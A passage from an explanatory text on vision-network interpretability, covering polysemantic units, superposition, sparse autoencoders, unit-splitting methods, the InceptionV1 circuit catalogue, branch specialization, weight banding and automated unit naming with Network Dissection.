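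Polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret. Suppose two units have five meanings each, and the weight from the first to the second is 0.4. That one weight applies to all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings. Perhaps training made it positive because the first unit responds to wheels, the second responds to cars, and wheels are evidence for cars. The other 24 pairs may be side effects that weights from other units cancel. The weight alone doesn't show whether this is the case. With a third such unit in the chain, there are 125 combinations of meanings.

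### The car circuit

In at least one case, InceptionV1 forms polysemantic units by mixing things it had already separated in an earlier layer. A unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, this unit's signal goes to several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than to another clean car detector.

Olah and colleagues think that this arrangement saves units for more important tasks. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. For example, suppose unit $U$ responds to dogs facing left, unit $V$ responds to dogs facing right, and a car activates both:

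| Image | $U$ | $V$ | Later car unit: $\max(0,\, U+V-1)$ | Later left-facing dog unit: $\max(0,\, U-V)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two dogs in one place, facing opposite ways | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Units $U$ and $V$ together represent three features, and the later units produce a wrong output only when two dogs overlap. But neither $U$ nor $V$ represents only one feature any more.

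Olah and colleagues call polysemantic units "in some sense, deliberate". The circuit does show that these units can form after a network has already separated the features, but it is only one circuit, and it doesn't show that a shortage of units caused them to form. The layer after mixed4c is slightly larger, with 528 units instead of 512.

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues call this way of storing features superposition: a layer holds more features than it has units by spreading each one over several units. The simplest case in geometry has three features in a layer of two units. We can draw the layer's activations as a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit, and give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

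$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the layer's activations are $x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3$. A later unit can read feature 1 by using $d_1$ as its weights:

$$r_1 = \max(0,\; d_1 \cdot x) = \max\left(0,\; f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3\right)$$

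| Active features, each at strength 1 | Sum before the ReLU | Reading of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the reading is exact because the ReLU removes the interference. When two are active, the reading is half what it should be. When all three are active, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as for an image with none of them.

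The scheme therefore works only if features rarely appear in the same image. If each feature is active in 1% of images, independently of the others, other features interfere with feature 1 in about 2% of the images that contain it. That figure rises to 75% if each feature is active in half of all images.

The two units are polysemantic in this scheme, even though each feature has its own direction. The vertical unit's activation, for example, rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. The drawing allows negative activations, which a ReLU can't produce, but the example with dogs and cars shows that a similar scheme can work without them.

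Larger layers can represent many more features with little interference between them. A layer of $n$ units has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically interfere by about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$, compared with 0.5 in the example. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference is typically about $0.04 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.2$. With 500 active, it would be about 1, as large as the feature itself.

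A feature can also involve several units without superposition. Anthropic, an AI company, calls this composition in a note that uses coloured shapes as an example. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of four colours and one for each of four shapes. Its eight units can represent 16 combinations. The unit for red responds to both red circles and red squares because it detects red. Anthropic sees a trade-off between composition and superposition, partly because composition makes several features active at once, which is when superposition fails.

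### Single units compared with other directions

If features are directions, single units may deserve no special attention. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a network for handwritten digits and with AlexNet. It compared the images that most activated a single unit with those that gave the highest value for a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of units. The two sets seemed equally meaningful. In the digit network, for example, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The paper concluded that the information is in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

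The test by Szegedy and colleagues is weak evidence for their conclusion, because they judged a few rows of top images by eye. Similar images produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the top images for almost any direction will probably resemble one another. They acknowledge that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on other images. The ablations by Zhou and colleagues also count against Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion, since removing random directions harmed the worst-affected categories less than removing single units did.

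There is also a theoretical reason to expect single units to be special. Without ReLUs, we could rotate all the directions in a layer, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get the same outputs. This no longer works with a ReLU, because it acts on each unit separately. For example, a ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees to ($\sqrt{2}$, 0), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

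Klindt and colleagues extend this argument. If one of two units has a positive pre-activation and the other a negative one, only the first is active after the ReLU and has to represent the image by itself. Units that are often active alone should therefore be easier to interpret. Klindt and colleagues did find lower interpretability scores for units that tended to be active together with others.

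Even so, their clustered directions scored higher than single units. Each direction was the centre of one of 256 clusters of activations, from a layer of 256 units in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Klindt and colleagues also tried adding pairs of units together and measured

$$\text{synergy}(a,b) = \mathrm{II}(a+b) - \max\big(\mathrm{II}(a),\, \mathrm{II}(b)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{II}$ is their interpretability index. Most pairs scored lower than their better unit, but a good fraction scored higher. Units that already scored well gained the least from being paired. Clusters also scored higher than single cells in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques.

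Clusters have a built-in advantage over individual units on the index, because the index measures how similar the top images are and clustering groups images with similar activations. An untrained network also showed a gap between clusters and units, so the gap alone can't show that training stored features in superposition.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, asked people instead. In three experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 answers about a ResNet-50 and a VGG16, with 80 units from each network. The task was a version of the two-photograph test, with either single units or learned directions. The directions came from a non-negative matrix factorization,

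$$A \approx Z D^\top, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

where each row of $A$ holds a layer's activations for one image, each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ lists how much of each direction an image contains.

People did better with the learned directions than with units in every experiment, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is the best evidence here that people find directions easier to understand than units, but it covers only strong activations, since the reference images came from the 150 that activated a unit most strongly.

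Colin and colleagues also measured how close each direction is to a single unit. For a direction $d$ in a layer of $p$ units, the score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of its non-negative entries and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is its length. In a layer of four units, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The directions in ResNet-50 were spread over more units than those in VGG16. ResNet-50 also turned out to be the easier network to interpret, but only when people compared directions. A ranking of networks by their single units may therefore partly reflect how much each network spreads its features.

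### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering and matrix factorization are two ways to look for directions. The most common method now is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a layer's activations $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) \ge 0$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions, usually several times as many as there are units. An encoder, itself a layer of weighted sums and ReLUs, calculates the strengths $f_i(x)$. Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to minimize

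$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, also called the L1 penalty, which favours explanations with few active directions.

The three features at 120 degrees show why this can work. When only feature 2 is active, the layer's activations are (−0.5, 0.87). We can write them as $d_2$ with a coefficient of 1, at a penalty of $1\lambda$, or as 0.5 along the negative horizontal axis plus 0.87 along the vertical axis, at a penalty of $1.37\lambda$. Both reconstruct the point equally well, so minimizing the loss leads to the feature's own direction, which has the lower penalty.

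Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1. She sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet training image, choosing positions with larger activations more often because most positions show backgrounds and produce small ones. Training used five billion activations. The autoencoders had between two and eight times as many directions as units, and $\lambda$ ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.000005. In mixed3b she used only the 5×5 branch.

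One direction in conv2d1 responds to gradual changes in brightness. Its largest contributor is unit 44, which the Circuits team had been unable to categorize. The autoencoder divided this unit's activity among directions for colour contrast, complex Gabor filters and brightness gradients at several orientations.

Gorton tested the curve directions in mixed3b on drawn curves, as the Circuits team had done for units. Some directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations that those detectors did not cover.

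These additional detectors may not be separate features. If a group of units represents orientation as one continuous quantity, as Fel and colleagues propose for curves, then no detectors are missing. An autoencoder would place its directions at some set of angles, and a larger autoencoder might place directions at more angles.

Gorton gives the example of a "double curve" unit in mixed3b (numbered 359 in her text but 349 in the figure caption), which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found three main directions for it, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with higher values of the penalty $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell, and the maximum activations of the two single-curve directions rose.

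A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a left curve activates the double-curve unit and a second unit, giving (1, 1, 0), and a right curve activates the double-curve unit and a third, giving (1, 0, 1). With one direction for each unit, a left curve needs two directions at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single direction pointing along (1, 1, 0) needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more this difference favors having one direction for each curve.

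The same calculation would apply to dogs' heads facing left and right, which are related. The penalty favours a split whenever a unit is active alongside different units for different inputs. The split therefore fits Gorton's view that the double-curve unit mixes two features, but it would also have occurred if the network used "curve at either of these angles" as one feature. Deciding between these explanations requires examining how later units use the signal.

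In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) continued this work in mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic units are more of a problem. Instead of using a penalty, his autoencoders keep the 32 strongest directions at each position and set the rest to zero. One reason for this design is that many directions in an ordinary sparse autoencoder may never activate, up to 90% in some cases he cites. His autoencoders have 16 times as many directions as the layer has units, so a layer of 512 units gets 8,192 directions.

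He trained the autoencoders on whole layers rather than single branches. In mixed4d, units in the 5×5 branch accounted for about 40% to 60% of a typical direction for animal parts, so an autoencoder trained on one branch would have captured only part of these features.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

A sparse autoencoder is used to find features across a whole layer. Other methods start from one polysemantic unit and separate its meanings according to what activates it. If unit 55 responds to a cat's face in one image and a car in another, different upstream units should activate it in each case.

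*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a unit into two "virtual" units according to which upstream units contribute to its activation. It takes the 100 images that most activate the unit and, for each image, calculates every upstream unit's contribution as its gradient times its activation. It then sorts the images into two groups by the similarity of these contributions and treats each group as a virtual unit. It assigns a new image to the group whose contributions are closer to that image's own.

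PURE was tested on the layer just before the output in three ResNets. In ResNet-50, it separated printed letters from orcas for one unit, and badgers from ketchup and mustard on hot dogs for another. Grouping the images by the activations of all units in the layer worked less well, because those activations depend on everything in the picture. For a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, an aeroplane or a boat elsewhere in the picture can make two images seem different. The upstream contributions that PURE uses depend only on what drives the unit being studied.

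Their results also suggest how common such units are. For a few hundred of the 2,048 units in this layer of ResNet-50, the 100 images that activated the unit most separated clearly into two groups. Most of the other units seemed to have fairly consistent meanings, but this count misses any second meaning that activates a unit too weakly to appear in its top 100 images.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on how we judge which images are related. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to measure how similar two images are. CLIP separated the images for unit 271 by object, into toy windmills and dogs, which makes the unit look polysemantic. But the contributions PURE computed were similar for both groups. The unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, including windmill blades and dogs' ears, so it would count as pure if we sorted the images by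 shape.

Virtual units help explain a unit, but researchers can't edit them because they aren't part of the network. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a unit that matters for two categories with two real units. A third unit, with a weight of −1, subtracts what the first two have in common, so the total equals the original activation.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, remove the need for category labels and for the subtracting unit. Their method divides a unit's incoming weights among several subunits. If an upstream unit contributes mainly to one group of images, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If no group clearly dominates, all the subunits share it equally. For example, suppose a unit has weights of 2 from an upstream unit for fur, 1 from one for violin strings and 0.6 from one for brightness:

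| | Fur | Strings | Brightness | Value when fur is 1, strings are 0 and brightness is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.15 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The subunits' values always sum to the original pre-activation, so splitting a unit doesn't change the network's behavior. This would be true even if we divided the weights at random, so it isn't evidence that the split is meaningful.

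The method also treats each unit on its own, so it separates the meanings within a unit but doesn't recombine a feature that is spread over many units. In the car circuit, it would ideally give each dog unit its own car subunit, but it wouldn't merge these subunits into a single car feature. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy.

### How far to trust the learned directions

Bağcı and colleagues also ran one of the most complete comparisons on a vision model so far. They replaced the activations in the last layer of the vision transformer DINOv2 with each method's reconstruction and measured how well the network still classified ImageNet photographs. The table shows some of the methods they tested. "Coherence" is the similarity of the images that most activate a direction. "Predictability" is how well a one-concept description predicts the direction's activation on all images,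 including weak activations.

| Parts into which the layer is divided | Accuracy with the reconstruction | Variance reproduced | Coherence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 84.3% | 100% | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 77.6% | 47.8% | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder that keeps the strongest directions | 82.2% | 88.6% | 47.6 | 26.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder with learned thresholds | 84.3% | 99.97% | 22.6 | 8.1 |
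| Sparse autoencoder that picks directions one by one | 82.9% | 90.3% | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| DUNE | 84.3% | 100% | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The ordinary sparse autoencoder lost more than half of the variance, and its directions were less coherent than single units. The autoencoder with learned thresholds reproduced nearly all of the variance, but its directions were also harder to interpret than single units. The autoencoders with clearly better directions lost around 10% of the variance and one or two points of accuracy. DUNE did best in this table, but its inventors ran the comparison. DUNE came second to a form of matrix factorization when three AI models judged the coherence of the top images instead.

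The penalty causes some of the reconstruction error. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and the autoencoder has learned the right direction, with length 1. The estimated strength $f$ that minimizes $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1. Keeping a fixed number of directions avoids this shrinkage but discards any additional features the image contains.

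The fall in accuracy in the table suggests that at least some of what the autoencoder loses matters to the network's accuracy, though the rest could be noise. Gorton and Bozoukov also trained mostly on strong activations to save computing time, so their autoencoders got little training in reproducing weak ones accurately. Oikarinen and Weng found that weak activations account for much of a unit's effect on the network in ResNet-50.

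The directions also depend on the researcher's choices. They change with $\lambda$, as the double-curve unit shows, and with the number of directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on a ResNet-18 and changed only how much each part of the reconstruction error counted. Giving more weight to units that already had consistent meanings made the learned directions' meanings more consistent too. Even with the same settings, two autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different directions, whereas the network's units are the same for everyone who examines it. In Bağcı and colleagues' comparison, the most stable kind of autoencoder reached an average similarity of 87% between runs, and DUNE reached 92%.

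Both studies of InceptionV1 rely on examples. Gorton calls hers a "very early report" and says she believes the examples are representative, but doesn't try to show it. Bozoukov's workshop paper also gives examples of a trend without a full list of the directions he found. Picking an interesting direction from thousands shows that the method can find such directions, but not how many of the others make sense. Colin and colleagues' experiments are more convincing in this respect, because they started from units in many layers that earlier researchers had sampled or that they had picked at random themselves.

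A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the correct list of features for a trained network. Researchers can draw scenes from known elements and check whether an autoencoder recovers them, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that such scenes lack the visual richness of photographs. Even if the autoencoder recovered those elements, that would not prove that the network uses them.

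Editing the network addresses this question more directly. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, use photographs to suggest what a direction means, then change its strength to see how the network responds. Bağcı and colleagues did something similar with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. They found the subunits that most supported answering "yes" to a question such as whether a picture contains a cake. When they suppressed those subunits, the model's description left out the cake. At several levels of success in removing an object, suppressing subunits preserved more of the rest of the description than suppressing single units or autoencoder directions did. This is good evidence that the subunits are useful for controlling the model, though several ways of dividing a layer could pass the same test.

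### Circuits made of directions

If researchers have good directions in two neighbouring layers, they can calculate the weight between any pair. For directions $u$ and $v$ and a table of weights $W$, at one position in the window, it is

$$u^\top W v = \sum_i \sum_j u_i\, W_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose each layer has two units, both polysemantic, and all four weights between them are 0.5. We can't tell from these weights what the connection passes on if we look at the units one at a time. Now suppose that in both layers cars correspond to the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and dogs to $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The weight from cars to cars is then 1 and the other three are 0, so the connection passes on only cars. For two units with five meanings each, the same method would replace one uninterpretable weight with 25 weights, one for each pair of meanings.

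The formula leaves out the ReLU of every unit that $v$ combines, so it has the same weakness as expanded weights. Bozoukov also describes tracing such circuits by removing a direction from one layer, finding where the next layer's activations change most, and looking for the direction closest to that change. One of his circuits starts in mixed4b with a direction for animals facing left and another for animals facing right. Both feed a direction for animals' faces in mixed4c, which feeds directions for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The first step joins left and right as the dog-head circuit does, but the directions it joins are not represented by any single unit.

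Units still matter when researchers analyse directions, because the network applies its ReLUs to units, and an exact calculation of what happens when two features coincide has to take this into account. In early layers, where units such as curve detectors mostly respond to a single feature, researchers lose little by starting with units and using directions for what the units leave unexplained. In deeper layers, the human experiments support using directions, but this introduces reconstruction error. The error grows if researchers replace several layers at once, because each layer's autoencoder then receives activations that the previous one has already distorted.

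## Cataloguing whole layers and comparing networks

The study of unit 379 examined one unit out of thousands in depth. In 2020 the Circuits team also tried to describe, at least briefly, every unit in the first five layers of InceptionV1, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. The team sorted these 1,056 units into groups that seem to detect similar things. The units make up about 18% of those in the network's twelve main layers, and they are probably the easiest to understand, because these layers are close to the image and their circuits are only a few steps long.

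The catalogue grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in the network. For each unit, the team looked at feature visualizations, photographs, incoming weights and how the next layer uses it. They wrote whole articles about a few units but spent only a few minutes on many others.

### From edges to small heads

| Layer | Units | What the main groups respond to | How they use the layer before |
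|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at an exact position (Gabor filters), contrasts between two colours | Weights on the image's colour values |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges with some tolerance for position (complex Gabor filters), colour contrasts | Add up filters at a single position |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures, one colour surrounded by another | Arrange edges in a 3×3 window |
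| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, changes from fine to coarse detail, black and white against colour | Arrange lines, tiny curves and textures |
| mixed3b | 480 | Boundaries between objects, more complex curved shapes, parted fur, very small heads | Combine curves, textures, colour contrasts and changes in detail |

The first layer is the simplest. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that covered the catalogue, reports that 85% of the layer's filters detect either lines or contrasting colours. The layer's filters are messier than those in the first layers of other networks. The team suspects that training barely reached the early layers, because InceptionV1 predates the techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

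Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are the negatives of each other. If one filter's weighted sum is $r$, its partner's is $-r$, and a unit in conv2d1 that adds up both activations computes (leaving out the biases)

$$\max(0,\, r) + \max(0,\, -r) = |r|$$

An edge with $r = 0.7$ gives 0.7, and so does the same edge with dark and light swapped, where $r = -0.7$. This is the earliest example of unioning over cases, the pattern in the dog-head circuit. The pairing also helps with position, because a single Gabor filter detects an edge only at some offsets and its partner detects it at the offsets the first one misses.

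About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 detect lines. Like the layer's other shape units, they respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape, so a small curve that touches a line detector's preferred line partly activates it.

In layers before mixed3a, colour units compare a colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow. From mixed3a on, many compare a colour with the absence of colour. This lets the network recognize greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

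The same layer has triangle detectors, which are built from line detectors. But later layers often seem to use them just to detect several edges at once or, together with many other units, to detect convex boundaries. The name "triangle detector" adequately describes what activates these units, but it would mislead readers about what they contribute.

Mixed3b contains both simple and complex features. Some of its units still detect one colour surrounded by another. Others combine curves into circles, spirals and S-shapes, or detect where fur parts by combining simpler fur textures that converge. The layer's boundary detectors combine several cues, including the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a. The team sees boundary detection as the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, because they reason that training creates an early feature only if later features benefit from it.

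According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, eight of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest weights from these detectors help to detect boundaries. Others detect bumps, lines, curves or textures. The detectors inhibit some later units, which then respond only where a surface continues without a break.

### How far to trust the groups

The team calls its groups ad hoc. It suspects that some are real divisions in the network, but describes many others as categories of convenience or says it has low confidence in them. The curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors have the best support, because the team tested them with drawn stimuli and read their circuits from the weights.

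Many units in mixed3b fit no group well. They respond to something more complicated than a simple pattern but less specific than an object. Some, for example, seem to be early versions of detectors for a part of an animal but still respond to many other things. A unit without a label may also respond to a mix of features that can be separated only by looking at combinations of units, as Gorton found for one unit in conv2d1.

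The online catalogue lets readers check the team's choices. For any unit, it shows the weights to the 50 most strongly connected units in the layer before and to 50 in the layer after, so readers aren't limited to the circuits the team picked as illustrations. This makes it easy to find a mistake in one entry, but it doesn't show whether the groups are the right ones. One test would be to have other people sort the same units without seeing the team's labels, then compare their groups with the team's.

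### Branch specialization

A catalogue gets shorter when one entry covers many units. Within a family of equivariant units, for example, one description of a curve detector and a list of angles can cover ten units. The team also found larger patterns that cover a whole branch or layer.

Nothing in the design of an Inception layer assigns a type of feature to any of its branches. Even so, similar features tend to end up in the same branch, as Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found. The 5×5 branch of mixed3a has only 32 of the layer's 256 units, but it contains all nine of the units that compare black and white with colour. If those nine units had been scattered at random, the chance of this would be

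$$\frac{32}{256} \times \frac{31}{255} \times \dots \times \frac{24}{248} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

In mixed3b, all 30 units that the team classed as related to curves are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 units. The chance of this happening at random is less than 1 in $10^{20}$. These probabilities are so small that it hardly matters how many groups the team looked at before choosing these two.

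Window size is another possible explanation, since the 5×5 branch has the largest windows and these may simply suit curves better. *Branch Specialization* points out that the 5×5 branch has no curve units in mixed3a and no colour units in mixed3b, even though these neighbouring layers have fairly similar features. Window size alone would not explain this difference.

The proposed explanation is a feedback loop during training. Training favors features in the early part of a branch that the later part can use, and the later part develops features it can build from the early ones. A small initial difference between branches could grow this way.

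The oldest example comes from AlexNet, whose designers split its first layers into two halves to train it on two graphics processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one half and colour detectors in the other. The same separation of features appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they divide the first layers of other networks in two, and when they train on photographs of places.

This consistency suggests that the branches reveal a division that would exist without them. To test this, the team took networks with no branches in their early layers and applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers. This method finds the main ways that units differ in their connections. The largest difference was between colour and black-and-white units, and the next largest seemed to be between fine and coarse detail.

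If that is right, a network with more than two branches should also separate fine detail from coarse. The team trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialized in fine black-and-white detail, one in medium detail mostly in black and white, one in medium detail in colour, and one in coarse detail in colour. The result fits the prediction, although it comes from only one network.

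In a published comment on the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes find it striking that such specialization needs no instructions specific to a branch. They write that many of their colleagues would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism.

Knowing which branch an unlabelled unit belongs to gives a reasonable first guess about what it responds to. In mixed3b, 31% of the units in the 5×5 branch are related to curves, compared with 6% of all units in the layer. The guess is less reliable in the later layers of AlexNet, where the specialization is so subtle that the team could not rule out that it was seeing patterns in noise. Bozoukov found examples of branch specialization in mixed4a to mixed4e of InceptionV1, using directions instead of units. The 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c mostly contribute to directions for animals in particular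 poses or positions, and those of mixed4d and mixed4e to directions for particular kinds of animal. Because these are only examples, nobody can calculate how unlikely the groupings would be by chance.

### Weight banding

In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, the weights of nearly every unit show the same horizontal stripes. Ludwig Schubert found them by accident and thought they were a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) used matrix factorization to reduce each unit's inputs to three groups and coloured each position in the window by group. The colours change from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right, so the units distinguish above from below and mostly ignore horizontal position. The final convolutional layers of ResNet-50 and VGG19 also have the stripes, but AlexNet's does not.

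AlexNet also differs in how it ends. InceptionV1 averages each unit's activation over the whole grid before the final weighted sum, which discards the unit's position in the image. AlexNet keeps a separate weight for each position. Petrov and colleagues therefore suspected that the stripes preserve some information about height before the averaging removes it. They tested this by changing a simplified network and retraining it:

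| Change | Result in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal stripes |
| All training images turned by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| No averaging before the final weighted sum | No stripes |
| Averaging only from left to right | No stripes, but stripes appear in the layer before |

Rotating the images also rotated the stripes, so the pattern comes from the photographs and not from a software fault. Vertical position probably matters more than horizontal position because people take photographs upright, with the sky above and the ground below. Removing the averaging gave the final weighted sum 49 times as many weights, one set for each position in a 7×7 grid, and the network began to memorize its training images.

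The last row surprised the researchers. If averaging from left to right preserves height, the network shouldn't need stripes anywhere, yet they moved back a layer. When the team repeated the main experiments on well-known networks, removing the averaging eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19. Averaging affects the stripes, but it can't be their only cause.

Petrov and colleagues hope that patterns of this size will help connect small circuits into a larger explanation. Weight banding lets us describe a property of a thousand units in one sentence, which a catalogue of individual units cannot do. But that property is which parts of the window the units draw on, not what they detect, so each unit still needs its own entry.

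### Naming units automatically

Sorting 1,056 units by hand was possible because a few people were willing to look at all of them. For larger networks, or for many networks at once, researchers have programs name the units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a procedure that treats each unit as if it were trying to outline a concept in a photograph:

1. Collect images in which people have marked where each concept appears. The researchers merged several datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but those for scenes and textures apply to whole images.
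2. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold $T_k$ that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and mark every pixel at or above the threshold. Call this region $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
4. Compare the region with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that people labelled as concept $c$, and give the unit the name of the concept that matches best.

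The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), added up over the dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the label "cat" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The union has 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. The researchers count a unit as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, because when the unit's regions and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of less than 8% of that area is enough.

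The fixed threshold also limits how high some concepts can score. A unit's regions cover about 0.5% of the pixels, whatever the unit detects. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. Even a unit whose regions contain only that colour would have an IoU of at most 0.5/9, or about 0.055. For a colour that covers 20% of the pixels, the maximum is 0.025, so no unit could count as its detector. This puts common concepts at a disadvantage, which may be one reason why the method has trouble with early layers.

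To check the names, the researchers showed raters 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active regions highlighted. The raters judged whether a phrase described most of them. The researchers then compared the program's names with earlier ones written by people, counting only units whose human-written description the raters had accepted.

| Layer of AlexNet | Units with an accepted human description | Human description accepted by a second group | Program's name accepted |
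|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program comes closest to matching people in the last layer, where units tend to respond to objects and their parts. It does worse in the first layers mainly because its list of concepts has few names for low-level patterns. The percentages also leave out units that people could not describe well. In conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or 54% of the whole layer. Because the raters judged only the most active regions, they could accept a name that does not predict the unit's weaker responses.

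This kind of measure matches unit 372 of mixed3b in InceptionV1 best to "cat", but the Circuits team thinks the unit detects whiskers pointing left. The two overlap because images with whiskers usually contain a cat. The program also weakly matched many mixed3b units that look like ordinary curve, boundary or eye detectors to objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect.

A longer list of concepts would help only partly. When the researchers merged their datasets, they ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", so even a label for whiskers would not have included their direction. The method would therefore at best give every member of a family the same name. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can't score well if it matches a concept missing from the data, however clear that concept is to people.

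Later methods go beyond the fixed list of concepts. Some join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, which would allow "cat's face OR front of a car" for a polysemantic unit. Others have a model write a free-form description or choose which experiments to run on the unit. CLIP-Dissect matches units to words without pixel labels, though its names fit best at a unit's strongest activations. More flexible language can describe a unit more exactly, but it can also fit the top images better without describing the unit's response to other images any more accurately.

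A better test of a name is to use it to find or generate new images, then check whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to other images. "Cat" might still pass for unit 372, because pictures of cats contain whiskers. Pictures of cats with their whiskers hidden, or with whiskers pointing right, would distinguish between the two descriptions. Someone has to think of the competing description first, and examining the weights can help with that.

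### What happens to the names when the layer is rotated

Counting the names lets us compare single units with other directions, even if individual names are unreliable. Szegedy and colleagues had concluded by eye that random directions are as meaningful as units. If so, a program should produce about as many names for random directions as for units.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in conv5 of AlexNet. They replaced the layer's activations $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a random rotation, so each new value is a weighted combination of all the units' activations. The rest of the network can undo the rotation before using the activations, so the network's answers don't change. But the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one value fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

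This is strong evidence that training aligns at least some concepts with individual units, as the ablations by Zhou and colleagues also suggested. It doesn't show that units are the best directions available, because a random rotation is a weaker baseline than the learned directions that Colin and colleagues tested.

### The same feature in another network

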